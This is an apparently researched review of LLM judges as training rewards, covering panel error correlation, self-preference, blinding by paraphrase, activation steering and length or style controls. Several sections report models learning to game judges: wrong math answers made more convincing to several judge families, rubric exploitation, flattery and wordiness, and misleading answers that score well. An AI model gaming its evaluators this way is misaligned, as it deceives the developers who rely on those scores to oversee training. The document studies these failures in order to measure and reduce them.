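The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the *K* answers, so it is enough to bound the largest error. For any λ > 0, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all *K* answers. Each term has a mean of at most exp(λ²*v*/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error has a mean of at most (log *K*)/λ + λ*v*/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2 log *K* / *v*).

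A similar argument bounds the quality the developer loses by not picking the truly best answer. The winner scored at least as high as that answer, so the panel's errors must have made up any difference in quality. The loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors, which averages at most twice the bound above.

The bound grows slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Going from 4 answers to 32 raises it by 58%, and going from 32 to 1,024 raises it by another 41%. Shared error greatly reduces how much searching a panel can withstand. With σ² = 1, a single judge choosing among 4 answers has a bound of 1.67 points. Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.4 reach that bound at about 20 answers, whereas nine judges with independent errors would reach it only at 262,144.

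The real harm can be much smaller than the bound. Across 120 simulated settings, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit and the lost quality never exceeded 12%. More seriously, the basic proof assumes a fixed source of answers, whereas training changes the model so that it writes more of what the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab extend the proof to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved throughout the search. Nothing guarantees that this condition holds during full training, so for a model in training, the formula shows which factors matter but does not ensure safety.

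Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the first flaw a model exploits in a judge is the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produces answers of that kind, and how often the judge wrongly accepts them. A model already writes its favorite phrases often, so even a mild preference for them in the panel could matter.

### Agreement doesn't reveal a shared error

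Afrin and Shihab prove that studying the judges' scores can't reveal shared errors without outside information or further assumptions. Let *h* be a bonus for any feature of the answers, adjusted to average zero across the answers to a prompt. Adding *h* to every answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged.

For example, suppose all the judges give higher scores to answers with headings. Either headings make the answers better, or every judge overrates answers with headings by the same amount. The scores would be identical in both cases, so we can't determine which is true from the scores alone. The *CARE* method avoids this limit by making assumptions about how the judges' scores depend on quality and other influences.

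Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal their shared error, *c*, either. If the judges are equally strict, the average spread of their scores around the panel's mean is Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*, which doesn't contain *c*. Judges can agree closely because they all make the same mistake, or disagree widely while their average is quite accurate because their individual errors cancel.

Finding the shared part of the judges' error requires a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as human ratings. If there is only one such measure and its score for an answer is too low because of noise, every judge appears to have rated that answer too high. The measure's noise therefore looks like shared error and adds its variance to the estimate of *v*.

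Two outside measures can remove this distortion. The developer subtracts each measure from the panel's score, which gives two estimates of the panel's error on every answer. The developer then calculates the covariance of the two estimates. If the measures' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, the noise cancels and the covariance equals the true *v*. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy measure gave estimates as high as 1.626, while two measures gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623.

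Two more language models would be poor outside measures because they may share the panel's biases. If they score headings as highly as the panel does, subtracting their scores removes the bias the developer is looking for. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The two models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math, where the researchers could also check the answers, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. It is hard to know which model to trust on open-ended writing, where style matters most.

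### What happened with real judges

Afrin and Shihab tested panels drawn from five reward models: three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, and the panel picked one. The panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single member, and it overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. It picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had one among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better than a plain average at picking correct answers.

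An earlier test used answers from two small models and measured their quality with another reward model. Going from one judge to a particular panel of four reduced the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but reduced the quality lost by picking the wrong answer by only 10% and 16%. The four judges had about 1.5 effective votes. A panel can therefore make the winning scores less inflated without choosing much better winners. Neither test shows whether mixing families helped, because the earlier one didn't compare a mixed pair with a same-family pair and the later one didn't report such a comparison.

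The researchers also ran a small training experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO). Both versions used a panel's average score to choose the preferred answers, but one trained on the prompts where the judges disagreed most and the other on randomly chosen prompts. After three rounds, an outside judge scored the first version higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three repetitions. The average difference was 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069), so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps. It also doesn't show whether a panel is better than one judge, because both versions used the panel.

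In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared panels with single judges as the source of rewards. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using up to five judges that scored answers against written criteria. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. A modified panel that gave more weight to confident judges and ignored answers on which the judges disagreed strongly beat every individual judge on two benchmarks.

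This is encouraging evidence that panels can improve training. Ignoring disputed answers removes cases where errors particular to individual judges are large, but it keeps answers that all the judges agree in overrating. The two benchmarks test medical and scientific answers, so the gains are weak evidence about whether the model's style became narrower.

### Fooling three families at once

In Zhou's math experiment, a small Qwen3 model came to accept nearly all of its own answers without becoming more accurate. The experiment also shows how badly a panel can fail. Zhou gave the model's answers from before and after training to judges that weren't involved in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

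| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three unanimously | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |

In this run, the panel accepted an answer only if the judges from all three families did, and it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The average over three runs was 65%.

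Correlated mistakes explain only part of this failure, because training on one judge's verdicts also made the wrong answers more convincing to all three judges. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, they would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training, up from 24% before.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Under any sensible voting rule, an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, so the panel also becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility rises. This applies to majority votes, averages and unanimity, so changing the rule can make the panel stricter but can't stop plausible mistakes from becoming more common.

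Using the unanimous panel as the training reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Training against the Llama judge alone left a 40-point gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy, compared with 61 points when the model judged itself. Some of that difference is probably because Llama was stricter at the start.

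The failure doesn't always happen. When Zhou repeated the self-training with a Gemma model, the acceptance rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

### Committing to an answer first

The best remedy in Zhou's study requires each judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept only a matching answer. With this rule, the Qwen judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. When it was only told to solve the problem itself before scoring, it accepted 71.9%.

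A judge that really works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its error rate. This judge got about 7% of the problems wrong when it solved them without seeing the model's answer. Using such blind solutions as the training reward also prevented the failure, with no false acceptances among about 380 wrong answers.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming test where a judge picked the best of 16 answers, having an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between acceptance and correctness from 38 to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

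### From arithmetic to style

Zhou's main experiment made this kind of failure unusually likely, because suppressing the model's reasoning left it with many wrong answers to make more convincing. But the failure can also occur when models write out their reasoning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), small Qwen models wrote out their steps on the same kind of math problem and started with accuracies of 33% and 61%. In 12 model-judge pairings, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points.

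Wang's results also suggest that a judge's skill can matter more than its family. Wang measured how far each judge moved from its initial rate of false acceptance toward accepting every wrong answer. The smaller Qwen model pushed a Llama judge 67% of the way, an OLMo judge 85%, and a similarly sized judge from Qwen's own family only 37%. The Qwen judge had started out as the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones.

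The failure extends to style more easily than the remedy does. A judge can write down the correct answer to a math problem and compare it with the model's, but a request for a wedding toast has no single correct answer. If a judge wrote its own toast first and then rewarded similar ones, it might strengthen its preference for its own style. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to written criteria instead, but leaves this to future work.

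Judges from different families can make the same error if the written criteria they share leave out something important, and adding more families to the panel won't fix that. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at Scale AI trained models against one judge and checked the results with a panel of three judges from different families. Using a stronger training judge reduced exploitation of the judge but did not eliminate it. Judges given the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model covered the listed points better but was less accurate, concise and relevant.

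There is also some evidence that open-ended answers can fool several judges at once. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model against a Qwen judge. The model learned to write misleading answers that scored well without doing what users asked. GPT-4.1 preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons. However, the Qwen judge had learned its grading from another OpenAI model, so it was somewhat related to GPT-4.1.

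### Tastes of one family and tastes of all

A panel should protect much better against a habit that only one model family rewards than against one that every family rewards. Suppose three judges from different families each give a plain answer 6 points, and one of them adds 2 points for a certain phrase. The phrase raises the panel's average from 6 to 6.67, but it gains nothing if the panel uses the lowest score instead. If all three judges add the 2 points, the average and the lowest score both rise to 8, and neither rule offers any protection. Real scores vary from answer to answer, so the lowest-score rule would weaken one judge's bias but not always remove it.

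How well a panel controls style therefore depends on which preferences its model families share. *CoEval*'s judges had opposite biases about length, and the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* differed in how strongly they preferred answers with unique content. Other preferences may be widely shared. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among known ways to exploit judges that work from written criteria.

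The best-known evidence that models resemble one another comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt typically came from about eight different models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

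Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these numbers exaggerate the convergence. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief could easily score 0.7.

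Some convergence remained after this correction. Pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But neither study compared the models with people, who might also choose the river very often. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the models are unusually alike.

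Both studies mostly measure what models write, not what they reward as judges. The two are plausibly linked. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favored predictable text more strongly than people did, so if models from different families write alike, they may find the same text predictable and reward it. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that the training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model favors predictable writing as a judge. Models could therefore come to write more alike without their preferences as judges becoming more alike.

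Jiang and colleagues also tested judges and reward models against ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers. Both kinds of scores matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is statistical, since correlations shrink when there is less variation to predict. The result also doesn't show that the judges erred in the same direction.

When the answers compared in training are almost equally good, small judging errors can decide which one wins, so stylistic preferences can easily affect the result. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that when the choice between two pieces of writing was a matter of subjective taste, language models picked the preferred one only 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On such comparisons, a panel's verdicts may depend more on its members' tastes than on quality.

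A developer can look for preferences specific to the training panel by keeping one judge from another family out of it. If that judge's scores fall while the panel's rise, the model is probably exploiting something that only the panel rewards. If both rise, the writing may have improved, or the model may have found something that all the judges overrate. In Zhou's panel experiment, the larger Qwen judge took no part in training but still accepted more and more wrong answers, so its approval was not evidence that the answers had improved.

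## Does hiding who wrote an answer stop a judge from favoring its own?

A developer can hide who wrote each answer instead of changing the judge. The simplest way is to remove names and labels. This takes almost no effort and eliminates the bias they cause, but judges often favor text like their own even without labels. Because the writing itself may reveal the author, the developer can also change a few words or have another model rewrite every answer in one neutral style. Rewriting can reduce the favoritism, but it also changes the writing that the judge is supposed to grade.

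### Removing names and labels

Changing only the author label on a text can greatly change how a model judges it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write blog posts on ten topics. The same models then voted for the best post on each topic, with no labels, true labels or false ones. Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes without labels, 11.3% when they were labeled as Gemini's and 51.4% when they were labeled as Claude's. Claude gave its own posts 46.7% without labels, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. Ten topics are too few for precise figures, but these swings are very large for identical text.

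Real names carry reputations, so this experiment can't separate a preference for oneself from a preference for Claude. Chae and colleagues avoided the problem by telling judges only that a selection of story ingredients was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Without labels, the judges showed no average preference for their own selections. With labels, they scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was theirs, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own. Compared with no label, six of them scored those selections higher and selections labeled as another model's lower.

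The effect also appeared with research proposals that another model had rewritten to make their styles more alike. The label "your own" raised their overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered them for feasibility, so a label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

Newer judges may be less sensitive to names, at least when the name appears only in a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon four of Popov's own documents under six filenames, 152 times each. On average, naming the judge's own family instead of a rival moved the score by at most 0.1 points out of ten, and for two of the three judges the score went down. The effects on particular documents were much larger, and for Claude they ranged from −0.56 points on one document to +0.75 on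 another.

Popov then had models from the three families write 90 texts. Under a neutral filename, GPT and Gemini still scored their own family's texts 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. The expected scores account for how strict each judge was and how well each family's texts did with the other judges. Labeling a judge's own family's text with that family's name instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini. These two judges' favoritism came mostly from the text, so removing the label would leave it in place. This fits the earlier result on medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

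Labeling answers as human-written or model-written also affects a judge's choices. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o picked the first of two stories 78% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model. With the labels swapped, it picked the first story 62% of the time. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar bias in both people and models, even with labels as plain as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". A developer who mixes human-written answers into a preference dataset should therefore hide their origin from the judge, which may otherwise favor them because of the label.

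In a self-rewarding loop, every answer would carry the same author label, so removing it would change few verdicts. Even so, there is little reason to keep the labels.

### Can a judge recognize its own writing?

The usual explanation for why judges favor their own answers even without labels is that they recognize their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries and asked which one the model had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

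In later tests, models were worse at recognizing who wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten models which of them had written a given text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For texts of around 500 words, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with these families, so many of the guesses about authorship were partly guesses about quality. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Davidson and colleagues, in which models asked to find their own answer tended to pick whichever seemed best.

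The tests differ in difficulty, which may explain some of the disagreement. A model shown two summaries side by side can compare them, whereas Bai and colleagues showed one text at a time. Even in the 2024 study, GPT-4 almost never labeled a summary as its own when shown only one.

The link to favoritism has also weakened. Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary experiment with their control for judges' uncertainty. When GPT-4's summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 still gave it 47% to 49% of its support. But it gave 18 to 23 points more support to other models' summaries that had lost to the same opponent. By this measure, GPT-4 was biased against its own summaries. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so the standard itself came from a related model.)

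### Changing a few words

If judges favor their own answers because they recognize them, disguising those answers should reduce the favoritism. Mahbub and Feng tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026) with five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about passages averaging 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each choice. It then compared its own answers with the other models' answers, without labels showing who wrote them. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first.

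DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, although its answer was the right one in only 66% of the pairs. When a judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63 between identification and preference.

Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognize their own wrong answers and less likely to prefer them. In tests on four additional judges, the share of these cases that the judge got right rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points, and three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

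The altered answers don't seem to have lost because they were worse. People who compared the two versions of 500 answers saw no difference in quality. Judges also reacted much less to the same changes when the altered answer came from another model.

Disguising an answer can also lead a judge to reject its own answer when that answer is right. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge's own answer was right, disguising answers raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

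### Rewriting the answers

Changing two words helps, but trying to remove every difference in style backfired. Mahbub and Feng had each judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own words. They expected this to help more, but judges became better at identifying their original answers and favored them more strongly when those answers were wrong.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that recognition works on several levels of meaning. A judge can respond to familiar wording and to an opinion it shares. When the two answers sound alike, the judge chooses the one it agrees with, which is usually its own.

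They tested whether familiar writing or a judge's earlier opinion had more influence by swapping the explanations. The judge's wrong choice now came with an explanation by the rival, and the rival's right choice came with one by the judge. The three stronger judges picked the right answer more often after the swap, so familiar writing could outweigh their earlier opinion. The two weaker judges did worse.

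Mahbub and Feng consider a complete cure impossible because a judge would have to ignore its beliefs about what is correct. But a judge that picks a wrong answer because it seems right is confused rather than favoring itself, and no disguise can correct its mistaken belief about the passage. Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests that such confusion explains some judges' choices. On the same reading questions without any disguise, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B favored their own wrong answers slightly less than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout favored its own by 6.5 points. The control didn't cover DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five judges.

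The rewriting test is also limited because it changed only the rival's answer and put it into the judge's style instead of a neutral one. A judge rewriting an answer it thinks is wrong might also make it less convincing, and human readers checked the synonyms, not the rewritten answers.

Li and colleagues came closer to a neutral style in their study of preference leakage, a judge's favoritism toward "student" models trained on the judge's answers. They had Qwen3 8B, which was neither a judge nor a teacher in this test, rewrite the students' answers. Each rewrite was meant to remove one kind of clue while keeping the meaning. The table shows the leakage scores.

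| Pair of judges | Original answers | Style removed | Format removed | Wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Removing style, such as tone and sentence rhythm, roughly halved the favoritism for GPT and Gemini. For Llama and Gemini, every version removed less than a quarter of it. GPT and Llama had little leakage to begin with.

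The three clues overlap, since the three reductions for GPT and Gemini add up to 22.5 points, more than the original score of 17.5. Qwen can hardly change an answer's tone without changing its words, and having one model rewrite all the answers may make them more alike. A control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without trying to remove any clues would have shown how much of the reduction came from rewriting alone, but the study doesn't report one.

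Paraphrasing did not help in Li and colleagues' other test, which used pairs of answers that people had already compared. They measured how often the judge wrongly preferred the answer from a related model, minus how often it wrongly preferred the other answer. This gap was 17.8 points originally and 18.7 after paraphrasing. The best method left the answers undisguised and reduced the gap to 7.3. It estimated the judge's bias on similar examples set aside for that purpose, then corrected the verdicts for that bias.

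The type of question probably explains part of the difference between Mahbub and Feng's rewriting test and the leakage scores in the table. The two answers in their test always disagreed about a fact, so a judge could still prefer its own conclusion after rewriting had removed the style. Li and colleagues used mostly open-ended prompts, where judges have more room to reward style. Even on those prompts, rewriting left at least half of the favoritism in the pairs that showed a lot of it.

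### Must a judge recognize an author to favor one?

Hiding who wrote an answer apparently doesn't stop a judge from favoring its own. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 to identify answers by student models trained on their own writing. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time when they saw one answer and 30% to 52% of the time when they chose between two, no better than guessing. Some of the judges still strongly favored their own students. The answers did contain plenty of clues to their origin, because a small language model trained to tell the three groups of students apart was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

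Mistral Small 24B, one of Mahbub and Feng's additional judges, shows the same gap with its own text. It correctly identified its answers only 8% of the time, but it chose its own wrong answer over a right one in 73% of cases. In a small programming test, another model rewrote Llama 3.3 70B's faulty code in a different style without changing what the code did. Llama then chose GPT-3.5's correct code over its own 55% of the time, up from 23%, although its ability to recognize its own code had barely changed.

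The familiarity explanation accounts for these results more easily. A judge that favors text it finds predictable can favor its own writing without recognizing who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that, even when nobody asks about authorship, models are more certain about what to write next after reading their own text than after reading another model's. The difference remained when the researchers told all the models to write as pirates, so a strong shared style did not hide it.

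A judge's preference may also influence its guess about authorship. If a model tends to say it wrote whichever answer seems best, recognition and preference will be correlated even if recognition does not affect the verdict. The fine-tuning experiments of Panickssery and colleagues are the best evidence against this explanation, because they changed recognition first and preference changed with it. But training a model to detect its own style could also have made it react more strongly to that style in general. The label experiments do show that a judge's belief about authorship can change its scores. Recognition therefore probably adds to favoritism where it occurs but is not necessary for it.

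Asking the judge who wrote an answer is therefore a poor test of blinding, because a judge that can't recognize its own answers at all can still favor them. Developers can test blinding better by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of outside judges, before and after disguising the answers.

### Changing the judge's internal activations

Another approach leaves the answers alone and changes how the judge processes them. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The majority verdict of three outside models served as the standard. The method, called activation steering, has three steps:

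1. Record the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, during biased and unbiased verdicts.
2. Average each group and subtract the biased average from the unbiased one.
3. Add a scaled version of this difference to the judge's activations whenever it compares two summaries.

The researchers also tried finding the adjustment by optimization. They compared both methods with training the judge on the outside models' verdicts by direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows how many of the judge's original verdicts each method reversed when the summaries had no author labels. A good method would reverse most of the biased verdicts and few of the others.

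| Method | Biased choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering by averages mostly led the judge to choose the other summary, whether or not its own was better. Steering by optimization reversed about half of the correct verdicts. DPO corrected fewer biased choices but did far less damage. Warning the judge about its bias corrected none of its biased choices.

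Even reversing 97% of the choices may not be an improvement. In a manual check, people agreed with 80.2% of the outside models' verdicts overall but with only 43.8% in the supposedly biased cases. If the people were right, Llama was usually justified in choosing its own summary in those cases, and reversing nearly all of those choices would make it a worse judge.

Steering also requires access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It's unclear what steering would do in a self-rewarding loop, where the judge writes both answers and so can't be pushed toward another model's.

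### What happens to the training data?

None of these experiments trained a writing model on the blinded verdicts. A developer who did so would also have to decide whether the model learns from the original answers or the disguised ones. Evaluation doesn't raise this question, because the disguised answers are no longer needed once the judge has chosen a winner.

Suppose the judge sees rewritten answers but the model trains on the originals. If the rewriting completely hides a verbal habit, the judge can't reward it directly, so the habit stays at its current rate instead of fading. The habit can still grow if it appears more often in the answers with better content, because the judge then rewards it indirectly.

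Partial blinding only slows the growth, as adding two neutral judges to a biased one does. Replacing two words would probably slow it less than a full rewrite would, because the length, headings and most of the phrasing stay the same. Mahbub and Feng also changed only one answer in each pair, but a self-rewarding loop would require altering both.

Training on the rewritten answers instead would replace some of the model's habits with the rewriter's. If Qwen rewrote every answer, the model would gradually learn to write like Qwen.

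Rewriting can also remove what the judge is meant to grade. A neutral version of a factual answer may keep everything important, but the quality of a wedding toast depends mostly on its wording, so the judge would mainly be grading the rewriter's prose. A developer could have one judge grade the content of the rewritten answers and another grade the style of the originals, but the second judge's preferences would then shape the model's style just as before.

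## What do length and style controls correct, and what do they miss?

A developer can also leave the answers unchanged and correct their scores for length and formatting. Applying these corrections to a ranking of finished models makes the comparison fairer but doesn't change how the models write. A length or style control can slow the growth of a habit only if it changes the rewards, the preference pairs or the training objective.

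### Adjusting a ranking

AlpacaEval, a popular test in 2024, had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo had also written. The judge favored longer answers, which made the test easy to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own baseline answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

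Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. Because the baseline never changes, the predicted probability that a model wins on prompt *x* simplifies to

logistic(θ + φ × tanh(*d*/*s*) + ψ × γₓ),

where logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Here θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. The length difference is *d*, its standard deviation is *s*, and φ is how strongly length sways the verdict. The tanh function keeps very large differences from counting for much more than large ones. The last term allows for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. To get the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set *d* to zero, which removes the length term, and average the remaining probabilities over all the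 prompts.

This example uses invented numbers and omits the prompt term. On half the prompts, a model's answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins 45% of the time. On the other half, its answers are 400 characters longer, and it wins 64% of the time. Its raw win rate is therefore 54.5%. The standard deviation of the length difference is 200 characters, so the length feature is tanh(2) = 0.964 on the second half. The values θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8 fit these results, because logistic(−0.2) is 45% and logistic(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.964) is 64%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 45% on every prompt, and this is the adjusted win rate.

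The adjustment attributes the whole gap between the two halves to length. If the model wrote more on the second half because those prompts needed longer answers, and won for that reason, the adjustment wrongly lowers its score.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three instructions. After the adjustment, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The largest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues note that these falls would be expected if those models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

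The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a similar control there. The Arena already used a regression that gives each model a strength score and predicts the winner from the difference between the two scores. Style control adds four features: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The regression then normalizes these values.

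In LMSYS's style-control model, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit higher on the normalized length scale would win about 56% of the time, while an answer one unit higher on the list scale would win 50.8%. Under style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that something else could raise both length and quality, such as a worked explanation for a reasoning question.

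The site, now called Arena, still publishes a style-controlled ranking of text models. After andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the published data lacked Gemini Flash 3.5, Arena's staff added it. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for length, formatting and loading time.

*Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the features Arena controls for, after newer models had started to sound more emotional. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

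### Changing what the model learns from

AlpacaEval's length-control formula can't pick winners in a self-rewarding loop, where both answers come from the same model. Neither answer has an advantage in overall model strength, so once the length term is removed, the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Training needs a control that can still distinguish between two answers from one model, and developers have several such controls.

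With a **length penalty**, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. If the penalty is 4 points per 100 tokens, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another must score 2 points higher before the penalty to get the same reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test of such a penalty by Miao and colleagues on three models. The penalized model's win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which the penalty did not discourage.

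**Separate scores for length and quality.** ODIN, a method from 2024, gives a reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the developer discards the length output. In 2025, Bu and colleagues kept the length output and learned how much weight to give it on each prompt, since some prompts call for long answers. They used reinforcement learning to train one model with this reward model and another with an ordinary one. GPT-4o preferred the first model's answers in 37% of comparisons and the second's in 28%. The first model's answers were also shorter (228 tokens against 261). In the same experiment, their version of ODIN won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%.

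Direct preference optimization (DPO) implicitly rewards an answer according to how much likelier the trained model is to write it than the frozen copy is. The R-DPO variant adds a length penalty to the training objective. In theory, its ideal result is the same as subtracting a fixed amount per token from this implicit reward. SimPO drops the frozen copy and divides an answer's log-probability by its length. The evidence for these variants is mixed. In a 2025 test on Llama 2 70B, R-DPO shortened answers, but the length-controlled win rate stayed flat or fell. The 2026 paper on C2PO, a method that also divides by length, reported gains on bias tests while scores on general knowledge and math held steady.

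In a self-rewarding loop, the developer can correct for length by marking as chosen the shortest answer that scores almost as high as the best one. This needs no regression, but the developer has to decide how close the scores must be. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the rule decides one pair in six and the judge decides the rest, longer answers win 0.6 × 5/6 = 50% of the time, which removes the bias. If the rule decides two pairs in five, longer answers win only 36% of the time, and the model's answers will get shorter each round.

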